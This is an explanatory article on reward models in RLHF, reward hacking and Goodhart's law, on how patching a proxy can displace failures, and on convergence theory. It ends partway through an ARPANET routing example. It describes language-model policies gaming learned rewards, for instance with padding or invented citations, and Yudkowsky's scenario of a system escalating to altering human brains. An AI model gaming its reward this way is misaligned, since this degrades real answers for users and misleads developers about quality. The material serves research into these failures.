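# When fixes to a learned training signal cause new failures: repeated patching against a proxy metric

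## What a learned training signal is and how it gets fixed

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train them to predict text and then to give answers that people find useful. This later training needs a signal that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can supply the signal by checking the result. Nobody can write such a program for a short story or a reply to a distressed person, so developers collect judgements of sample answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its output as the signal. The second model is called the reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

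A reward model is an approximation and has errors. When training against it produces unwanted behaviour, developers usually change the signal and train again. Sometimes this fixes the problem, but sometimes a different unwanted behaviour replaces the old one, or the answers get worse while their scores improve.

### From pairwise judgements to a score

To build a reward model, developers show a judge one prompt with two answers and ask which is better. The judge may be a crowd worker, a specialist or another AI model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 samples based on annotations by clinical psychologists to train a model that scores replies in counselling conversations.

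The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number instead of text. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects this number to the judgements. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

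Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference d is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, so a judge should pick A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B.

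The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 5 means little on its own. The training data also do not determine how the model should score an answer unlike any the judges saw. The judgements are noisy too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. If judges tend to pick the longer of two answers, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher.

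### Training against the score, and the KL penalty

The model being trained is called the policy. In Baldo and colleagues' procedure, the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. An update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. They ran 200 steps of 512 answers each. No human judge reads the answers during training.

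To keep the policy from wandering far, developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with:

reward = r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each answer to the starting model's. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

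In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert derives the policy that maximises this penalised reward. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The result depends heavily on β. If the starting model gives an answer once in a million tries, and that answer scores 2 points above everything else, its probability rises to about seven in a million with β at 1. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 485 million and the policy gives that answer almost every time. The calculation is the same whether the answer is a real improvement or an exploit, so a penalty strong enough to keep out exploits also keeps out good answers that the starting model rarely gave. Coste and colleagues found this drawback when they relied on the penalty alone. The weight that stopped the decline in quality also reduced final performance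 considerably.

In early work on language models, according to Lambert, a feedback controller raised β when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target, by at most 2% per adjustment. Many developers have since dropped the penalty, including the makers of the 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert links the penalty's smaller role to the spread of rewards that a program can verify, which he considers much less prone to the failures described next.

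### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measured quantity that developers optimise in place of the outcome they want. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without serving the intended goal. For example, when Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on the counselling reward model alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. A policy trained on a reward model for fiction put the word "galactic" into nearly every story, whatever the prompt.

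Papers use the term "reward hacking" differently. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting it, applies the term to exploiting tests as well as training signals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes exploiting a learned reward from gaming visible tests, tampering with the environment that runs them, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against counting these together in one rate.

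Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy score keeps rising while the wanted outcome gets worse. In the counselling experiment, the policy's score on MindEval, an external benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step, while the reward model's score kept rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy scores better on the proxy even with new prompts, but the proxy does not quite measure the wanted outcome. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model, which they treated as the truth and used to label the proxy's training data.

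Goodhart's law describes the general problem. Writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional one, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest measurements also selects favourable noise. This happens with any inexact measure. In the extremal one, optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal one, the intervention breaks the connection between them, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In the adversarial one, somebody with other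 aims exploits the measure. A policy trained on a reward model is subject to at least the regressional and extremal mechanisms, because the judgements are noisy and training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the judges compared.

### Kinds of fix

A fix is a change made to the training signal to remove an observed failure. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) sorts existing defences into restraints on the policy (such as the KL penalty), improvements to the reward model, and corrections for a known bias (such as length). In practice, a developer with a misbehaving policy has four main options besides adjusting β.

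The most direct fix is to collect examples of the failure, label each as the worse answer in a pair, and retrain the reward model. Baldo and colleagues did this with about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer had a high score from the old reward model and showed none of the exploits they had catalogued, while the rejected answer showed at least one.

Another option leaves the reward model alone and subtracts something from its score. In the main method of the same paper, a language model inspects the policy's answers every five steps and writes descriptions of behaviour that the reward model seems to favour wrongly. A judge model then checks every answer against the current list:

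reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of listed behaviours in y)

With λ at 0.5, the counselling policy's final MindEval score was 3.80 instead of 3.37. *IR³* (2026) takes a related approach. It estimates which part of a learned reward reflects hacking, then drops that part, subtracts it, or caps it with a multiplier that grows whenever the hacked part exceeds a ceiling. In both approaches, subtraction can correct only for behaviour that a person or model has identified.

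Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to do this: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. For example, if five models give an exploit scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and each gives an honest answer 1.5, the mean favors the exploit, 2 to 1.5. The lowest score favors the honest answer, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also favors the honest answer, because it lowers the exploit's score to 0 and leaves the honest answer at 1.5. None of these rules helps when all five models share an error, which is a real concern when they were trained on the same judgements.

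Finally, developers can replace the measure, for instance with unit tests for code or with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model applies. The new measure has gaps too. Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

### Training on a signal and choosing between signals

Training automatically optimises a policy against the reward over many thousands of answers. Developers carry out a second optimisation when they try several fixes, train a policy with each, and keep the fix whose policy scores best on some test. The test might be a benchmark, a panel of raters, or a count of the failure they wanted to remove. Like the reward, the test is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too.

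Random error alone can make one fix look better than others. If ten fixes work equally well and the test's random error has a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring fix will on average appear about 1.5 points better than the typical one.

Still, using a test to select models puts far less pressure on the test than training against it does. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model (one with aims its makers did not intend) nine times in ten. The developer's test passes nine in ten aligned models and one in ten misaligned ones, so a model that passes has an even chance of being aligned, up from one in ten. If the developer instead trained a model on the test until it passed, the pass would be much weaker evidence of alignment.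 The post compares this to offering a million pounds to the first passer-by who can say a certain phrase in French. The winner will probably be a French speaker if nobody knows the phrase in advance, but may be anyone who has looked it up if a poster down the street announces it.

The advantage can be small. The same post considers a harder case in which 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Passing the test then raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 2%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it, and that this choice determines what developers can still measure afterwards.

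A developer who uses test results to design each new fix feeds information about the test into the training signal. This may not matter much over three rounds, but over hundreds of automated rounds it comes close to training on the test. Judging a series of fixes fairly therefore requires a held-out measure that developers have used neither to train the system nor to choose the fixes.

### What can happen after a fix: a length penalty

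Suppose a reward model scores an answer on its real quality, then adds half a point for every 100 words and 2 points if the answer contains citations, genuine or not. The developers have noticed only the preference for length. The figures below are invented.

| Answer | Real quality | Original score | Minus 0.5 per 100 words | Minus 2 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 200 words | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
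| Padded to 600 words | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| Invented citations, 200 words | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Broken off at 50 words | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The padded answer ranks highest on the original score, so training produces padding. Without the citation bonus, subtracting 0.5 points per 100 words would rank the sound answer highest and remove the failure. Subtracting 0.3 would only reduce the failure. The padded answer's lead over the sound one would fall from 1.5 points to 0.3, and a policy that started with the two equally likely and was trained with β = 1 would pad 57% of the time instead of 82%.

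With the citation bonus in place, the same 0.5 penalty gives invented citations the highest score. This is a displaced failure, because the weakness was there from the start but padding outscored it until the fix. Real quality also drops from 1.5 to 0.5, which is net degradation, meaning worse real performance than before with all failures counted. A displaced failure doesn't always cause net degradation. If the answer with invented citations had a real quality of 1.7 and a bonus of 0.8, its scores would be the same and the failure would still move, but users would be slightly better off. Overcorrection can also cause degradation, as in the last column, where a penalty of 2 per 100 words gives the broken-off answer the highest score.

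Answer length may fall from 600 words to 200 whether a fix succeeds or causes a new failure, so a developer who tracks only length can't tell which has happened. The developer needs to track the rate of the original failure, the rates of other failures, and real quality on a held-out measure, and compare each with a run without the fix. The runs must also be long enough for overoptimisation to set in, because a new exploit may take time to spread.

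The other failures are harder to deal with because nobody has a complete list of them. *HARVE* (2026), which proposes a way of editing reward models, lists candidates from legal writing, including fake statutes, Latin maxims without substance, and real citations that do not support the claim. It also lists two near opposites, replacing the answer with disclaimers and leaving out necessary caveats. Heavily penalizing either could plausibly encourage the other. For any exploit found, *EvalSafetyGap* asks researchers to report how they decided what counted as one, how many independent runs they did, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

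A reward model's accuracy on held-out judgements cannot replace these measurements. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the 15,000 corrective pairs, its accuracy rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. As with the old model, policies trained on the new one improved on MindEval for a while and then declined, but most of the exploits were different.

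## Theory: when repeated fixes converge and when they move the failure

A second round of corrective retraining in Baldo and colleagues' experiment might have removed the new exploits or produced a third set. Several formal models bear on which outcome to expect. Repeated fixing provably reaches the best possible outcome in some of these models but never converges in others. The result depends on what the developer knows when making each fix and how sharply the policy reacts to it.

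### A proxy that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective covers only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but a constraint limits them jointly, as a budget would, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step to increase the proxy until it can increase it no further.

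If this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because any resources left there could still be used to increase something the proxy counts. This isn't necessarily disastrous, but optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives real value below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states that reach any given level of value must form a closed and bounded set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

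The first condition is easier to recognise in terms of sensitivity, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as the value gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. The condition holds if value and resource use are both sums over the attributes, every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resource, and sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. They illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, optimising it for long enough leaves total value below where it started.

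Suppose an optimiser divides a budget of 12 among four attributes, and the true value is the sum of their square roots, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. If the proxy counts only some of the attributes but values those correctly, the optimiser splits the budget evenly among them and gives the rest nothing.

| Attributes measured | Allocation | Real value |
|---|---|---|
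| Two | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 |
| Three | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 6.00 |
| Four | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.93 |

In this case, the fixes converge. Each added attribute raises real value, no earlier failure returns, and the process ends when the list is complete. The reason is fairly general. The omitted attributes were already at their minimum values, so adding one to the proxy gives the optimiser a new option without removing any.

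Whether the two-attribute proxy does harm depends on the starting state. It raises value from 4 to 4.90 if the world starts with one unit of each attribute and 8 units unspent, but lowers value from 6.93 to 4.90 if the world starts with an even split. The loss can't be larger because an attribute at zero contributes zero. If value were the sum of natural logarithms and the floor were 0.01, the values in the table's three rows would be −5.63, −0.45 and 4.39. Lowering the floor could make the first two arbitrarily low, but each fix would still raise value.

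These fixes help because the proxy gives the correct weight to each attribute it counts. If an added attribute is weighted too heavily, the proxy can become more complete while the outcome gets worse. For example, if developers give the third attribute ten times its proper weight, it receives almost 11.8 of the 12 units, and real value falls to 4.12, below the 4.90 achieved when the proxy omitted that attribute. The two proxies produce equal real value when the third attribute has exactly four times its proper weight.

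A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post about optimising flawed measurements, objects that its model rules out improvements that make nothing else worse, such as going back to one's bed after sleeping on the floor. If every gain must make something else worse, it is hardly surprising that the attributes omitted from the measurement suffer. The model does let everything improve together while some of the budget is unspent, so the objection applies only once the budget runs out. It matters for language models because an answer can often become both clearer and more accurate, so optimising a proxy for one of those qualities may also improve the other.

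### Updating the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and replace the proxy or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed outcome. Between two inspections, the robot might ruin an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it measures, and no schedule of updates can rule this out.

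The result is better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this lets it raise a measured one. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes to which real value is most sensitive in the current state. Near that state, any increase in the proxy also increases real value. The sensitivities change as the state changes, so the person has to choose the attributes again before the state has moved too far, and the robot has to change the state slowly relative to the interval between inspections. The guarantee no longer holds once the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as the least sensitive measured one, which may happen well short of the best outcome.

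To reach the best outcome, the robot must also hold everything outside the proxy constant. In each round, the person can then give it a proxy covering only two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, and let it trade one for the other. In the square-root example, an initial allocation of 9, 1, 1, 1 is worth 6. Trading between the first two attributes gives 5, 5, 1, 1, worth 6.47. Trading between the first and third gives 3, 5, 3, 1, worth 6.70, and one more trade gives the even split, worth 6.93.

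Convergence requires two demanding conditions, though. In every round, the person must know how much each attribute matters at the margin, including attributes that have not yet caused trouble. The robot must also leave alone a presumably long list of things that nobody described to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the second condition is hard to meet. A developer who discovers an omitted quality only when users complain meets neither condition. The convergence comes from the person's knowledge of real value, which extra rounds of fixing do not supply.

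### When a smaller error does more harm

In the table above, real value rose as the measure got closer to the truth, but this does not always happen. Suppose honest work earns a score of 1 and does no harm. Exploit A earns an undeserved 5 and does 1 unit of harm, and exploit B earns an undeserved 4 and does 6 units of harm. The policy takes whichever option scores highest.

| Reward | Undeserved score, A | Undeserved score, B | Policy's choice | Harm |
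|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | A | 1 |
| A fixed | 0 | 4 | B | 6 |
| A and B fixed | 0 | 0 | Honest work | 0 |

The first fix makes the reward more accurate but multiplies the harm by six. The total undeserved score falls from 9 to 4. Error also falls, from 16 to 11, if it is measured as the sum of the gaps between each option's score and its real worth, with harm counted as negative worth.

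The example assumes that the reward does not account for harm. If it subtracted harm in the same units, A would score 4 and B would score −2, and fixing A would move the policy directly to honest work. The example also assumes that the fix is narrow. A change that took 4 points off both exploits would leave honest work tied with A, and a slightly larger one would make honest work score highest after a single round, as long as it did not penalise honest work too.

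For the failure to move to B, the policy must also be able to find B. Under the KL-penalty formula with β = 0.5, if A and B each start with a probability of 1%, fixing A raises average harm from 1.55 to 4.83. If B instead starts at one in a million, the same fix lowers average harm from 0.97 to 0.004, because B is too rare for its score to make it likely. The same fix to the same reward can therefore succeed or fail depending on how likely the starting model was to produce B.

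The order of the fixes also affects how much harm occurs along the way. Fixing B first would make harm go 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 6, 0, but a developer would have no obvious reason to start there, since the policy was not yet using B. If the list of exploits is finite and the fixes open no new ones, harm reaches 0 in either order. But a developer who stopped after fixing only A would leave harm at 6, when leaving the reward alone would have kept it at 1.

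*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a less artificial example. To reach a final goal worth a large reward M, an agent must pass through an intermediate goal, where its true reward is −1 per step. Reaching the final goal also commits it to a very long stay in a neutral state. If a proxy credits the intermediate goal with only a twentieth of M, the agent scores best on the proxy by staying there forever, because M averaged over the long neutral stay is less than that per step. Its true reward is then −1 at every step. The size of a proxy's error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, which depends on where the error falls.

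### Nearest unblocked strategy

Fixes can exhaust a list of two exploits, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a sufficiently capable system would keep finding new ones. His example, in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, is a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. After an upgrade it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and once they have penalised all the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalise giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. A penalty on persuasion restores good behaviour for a while. Eventually the system becomes too capable for anyone to edit, and it finds that it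 could alter human brains directly.

In every round, the programmers subtract a penalty that covers the bad plan they have seen. The next-best plan is likely to resemble the old one closely, since whatever made the old plan score well usually makes its neighbours score well. Yudkowsky gives three preconditions:

- The system searches for whatever satisfies a criterion, so that blocking one result leads it to similar ones.
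- The space of options is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours. Noughts and crosses fails this test, because one can check every square.
- The designers cannot state exactly what they value in that domain. Chess is rich, but a program can recognise checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of a good position.

The story also depends on the system gaining new options between rounds. Each penalty works on the options available when the programmers write it, and the failure returns after an upgrade adds more. A run of successful patches on one generation of a system is therefore weak evidence that patches will work on the next. Yudkowsky recommends confining a system to kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of allowing everything that isn't banned. The KL penalty is a mild version of this, since it favours answers that the starting model was already likely to give.

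A commenter, Paul, replied beneath the article that he mostly agreed, but saw it as an argument against one kind of design. He thought nobody would build a system to maximise some quantity minus an improvised penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed" and reasonable people would be working on something else. Yudkowsky answered that their real disagreement was probably about whether advanced systems would maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they would, including the approval-based designs that Paul preferred.

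Paul was too optimistic about what people would build. Baldo and colleagues, for example, built a counselling reward with a growing list of penalised exploits. But that reward also improved the policy's benchmark score, so the penalties did more than push the policy from one bad behaviour to the next. The training run was short and started from a model that already wrote sensible replies, which made it a much more limited search than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

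A commenter on a later post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, raises another objection, that the people who patch current systems know them well enough to write a "semi-general patch" and to recognise when they should fix the model instead. This is a fair point about the early rounds of the heroin story, where the programmers are very literal-minded, but it is weaker against the later rounds, where they do generalise and still miss something.

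### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

If patches keep missing things, it matters whether an incomplete proxy can still be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. In the paper, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable, and increasing the proxy never lowers the true reward.

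Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. Adding the bedroom at a weight of 1 fixes this. The proxy still omits the kitchen, but no change in which rooms are cleaned can now raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Then adding the kitchen at a weight of 3 would make the proxy hackable again, because the kitchen alone would outscore the attic and bedroom together. As with the square roots, a fix can add something that matters and still make the proxy less safe.

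That safety also depends on the robot not acting at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary their probabilities freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and outside those two cases, two linear functions always rank some pair of points in opposite orders. The result still holds for sets containing only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies.

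Repeated patching therefore cannot remove every possibility of hacking unless it produces a perfect ranking. With a finite set of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. This applies to a developer choosing among ten finished models, but the theorem does not show which proxy is unhackable, and reusing one test to make the choice introduces other errors.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of policies as evidence of hackability even if training would never reach them, and it gives an excellent policy with a low proxy score the same weight as a terrible one with a high score. They write that hacking had "usually been avoidable in practice". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and reward hacking occurs when a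 policy optimised for the proxy does worse than that base policy on the true reward. An imperfect fix can pass this test if it keeps the trained policy from doing worse than the base policy.

### Which Goodhart failures a fix can remove

The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished respond differently to fixes. Causal failures are the easiest to remove once developers have identified them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting on that score then yields longer answers that are no better. Developers who know this can use a correctly sized length penalty to remove length's contribution and keep the rest of the signal.

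Regressional failures come from noise, which a fix can reduce but not eliminate. Suppose real quality and the measurement error are both normally distributed with a variance of 1. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then on average only 2 points better. Averaging four judgements with independent errors raises that figure to 3.2. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of foundational problems in AI, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. But discounting can change which answer wins only when some scores are noisier than others. Otherwise it shrinks every score by the same factor and corrects only the developer's expectations.

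The damage noise can do depends on how likely very large errors are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats the score as real value plus an independent error. If the error has thin tails, like the normal distribution, selecting harder keeps finding better answers. If very large errors are common enough relative to very large real values, the average real value of the selected answers first rises, then falls back to that of a randomly picked answer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that in such cases the score and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. A fix that eliminates rare, very large errors therefore helps more under strong optimisation than one that lowers the average error.

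For extremal failures, collecting new judgements in the region the policy has reached repairs the measure there. The policy may then move to another region, which needs new judgements too. *Embedded Agency* describes these failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes abruptly as a system scales up. Repeated fixes converge if the policy runs out of new regions to move to, or if a constraint such as a KL penalty keeps it from moving far.

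Improving the measure works least well against adversarial failures, because the other party keeps the same aims and can study the new measure. The 2022 scaling-law experiments did not cover these failures, on the grounds that the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the paper warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

### Retraining when the data respond

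Repeatedly fixing a training signal as the policy moves into new regions has a mathematical counterpart in work by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). In *Performative Prediction*, they asked when repeated retraining settles if a model's predictions change the data it is meant to predict. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank usually responds by retraining on the new data, which changes the applicants' situation again.

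Their condition involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The curvature γ describes how sharply the training loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness constant β (unrelated to the KL coefficient) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

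ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that every assumption is needed. Retraining can fail to converge if the loss lacks curvature or smoothness, or if ε reaches γ/β.

Their one-variable counterexample is short enough to work by hand. The model is a single number θ that predicts an outcome y, and publishing the prediction moves the outcome to y = 1 + εθ. With squared error, γ equals β, so convergence requires ε below 1. Retraining sets the next θ to the outcome that the last one produced:

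θ(next) = 1 + ε × θ(current)

In a simple model, the outcome is y = 1 + εθ, where θ is the prediction, and each retraining sets the next prediction to the last outcome. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2, where prediction and outcome agree. With ε = 1.5, they are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and they grow without limit. Prediction and outcome would agree at −2 in this case, but retraining moves away from that value. If the outcome moves against the prediction, as in y = 1 − 1.5θ, the predictions are 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, and each correction overshoots by more than the one before. The same thing happens in engineering feedback loops with too much gain, where Bode's integral limits how much any redesign can help.

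Retraining can also fail to converge when the outcome responds abruptly to the prediction, even if the predictions don't grow. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A developer who adds a penalty when a failure is common and drops it when the failure disappears could cause the same kind of cycle.

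In RLHF, the reward model corresponds to the predictor and the policy's answers to the data. The sensitivity measures how much the answers change when the reward model changes slightly, and it can be very large when the KL penalty is weak. A stronger penalty or a shorter training run between fixes lowers it, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result requires a slow robot. This is only an analogy, because a neural reward model's loss lacks the curvature that the theorem requires.

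Reusing data from earlier rounds is of limited help in the worst case. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that, under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, plain retraining converges within a factor of two of the best possible rate for a class of methods that combine data from several past rounds.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good model. A stable model fits the data it causes, but a different model might cause data that it could fit better. The two models are close when the sensitivity is low and the curvature is high. A reward model would be stable if new judgements of the policy's answers no longer changed its scores. This could happen while a failure remains, if the judges don't notice it.

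### Repair against a reference policy

A more recent paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), gives a guarantee about real reward. Its method adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as an old controller or an imitation of human experts, and refits the correction to all the preferences gathered so far. The fitting rule leaves the original reward alone where it already ranked a pair correctly. Where it did not, the rule favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

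They prove that if the policy does not change from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. Roughly, this is because the last round already compared that policy with the reference. If the reference had been better, the preferences would have shown it, the corrected reward would have had to match them, and the policy would have changed.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Preferences must be free of noise and reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best possible one. The comparisons must cover everything either policy might do, and the corrected reward must agree with all of them. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing or that it will outperform the reference. For a variant that explores more deliberately, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also bound the total shortfall over T rounds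 by a multiple of √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. That result requires the true reward to be a linear function of known features.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method, without the extra exploration, on four simulated tasks with known reward hacks. In a traffic task, for example, rewarding average speed led the automated cars to block a motorway on-ramp. They generated preferences from the true reward and averaged each result over three runs. In every task, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference, and the method matched or beat all the alternatives by the end. Several alternatives oscillated or got worse as they collected more preferences. The researchers attribute this to small changes in the reward causing large changes in the policy's performance, and they consider such unstable methods impractical for anyone who cannot check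 the true reward.

Their own repairs also had a limit. When they trained policies for longer on the final repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic lockdown tasks, but it eventually deteriorated in the third task they report, giving insulin to simulated diabetic patients.

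## Documented cases from computer networks

Network engineers have spent decades repairing measures that their machines act on automatically, and they have documented this work in detail. What users want from a network is also fairly easy to measure, since engineers can time how long data take to arrive. Two cases have records complete enough to follow from one fix to the next. The first is how the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, chose its routes. The second involves buffers, the memory in which network equipment holds data waiting to be sent.

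### Routing by queue length

The ARPANET carried data in small packets. At each junction, a switching computer, which would now be called a router, chose each packet's next link. Routers gave every link a number, its routing metric, and sent packets along the path with the lowest total. The aim was quick delivery, so the metric was a proxy for the delay a packet would meet on that link.

*The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes three versions of this cost. In the first, designed in 1969, a router set a link's cost to the number of packets waiting for it at the moment of updating, plus a constant. Neighbouring routers exchanged tables of estimated distances every two-thirds of a second. This let traffic avoid busy links, which fixed routes would not have allowed.

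However, queue lengths fluctuated quickly at all levels of traffic, so a single reading predicted delay poorly. Routes oscillated, and the constant only partly damped the oscillation. Because link metrics changed so fast, the routers' tables also became inconsistent with one another, and packets could circulate in persistent loops.

### Routing by average delay

In May 1979 the ARPANET's engineers replaced both the link metric and the method of computing routes. Each router held a map of the whole network with the metric for every link, and calculated for itself the paths with the lowest total. A link's metric became the average delay of its packets over ten seconds, with a minimum value so that idle links would not count as zero. Routers announced a new value when it differed enough from the last one, and at least every 50 seconds.

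This fix was a large net gain. Khanna and Zinky call its performance "far superior" to that of the 1969 scheme. The loops disappeared, routes became steadier, and measured delay predicted future delay well under light traffic and usefully under moderate traffic. The new method probably ended the loops, but it was introduced together with the new metric, so it is impossible to tell how much of the overall improvement came from the metric.

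The problem appeared only under heavy load. On a quiet network, nearly all of a packet's delay is the time needed to put it on the wire and carry it to the other end, and neither depends on other traffic. On a busy network, most of the delay is waiting, which depends on where other routers send their packets. When a router reported a long delay, the others moved their traffic elsewhere and the delay disappeared. The reported delay was an accurate measure of the last ten seconds but a poor forecast of the next ten, much like the bank's default predictions in Perdomo and colleagues' example.

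Khanna and Zinky illustrate this with two identical links, A and B, that join two halves of a network. In the simple queueing model they use, delay is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of a link's capacity in use. If all the traffic between the halves took one link and filled 80% of it, that link would have five times the delay of an idle one.

1. All the traffic happens to be on A. After ten seconds, the routers announce a cost of 5 for A and 1 for B.
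2. Every router receives the announcement and recomputes its routes at almost the same moment. All the traffic moves to B.
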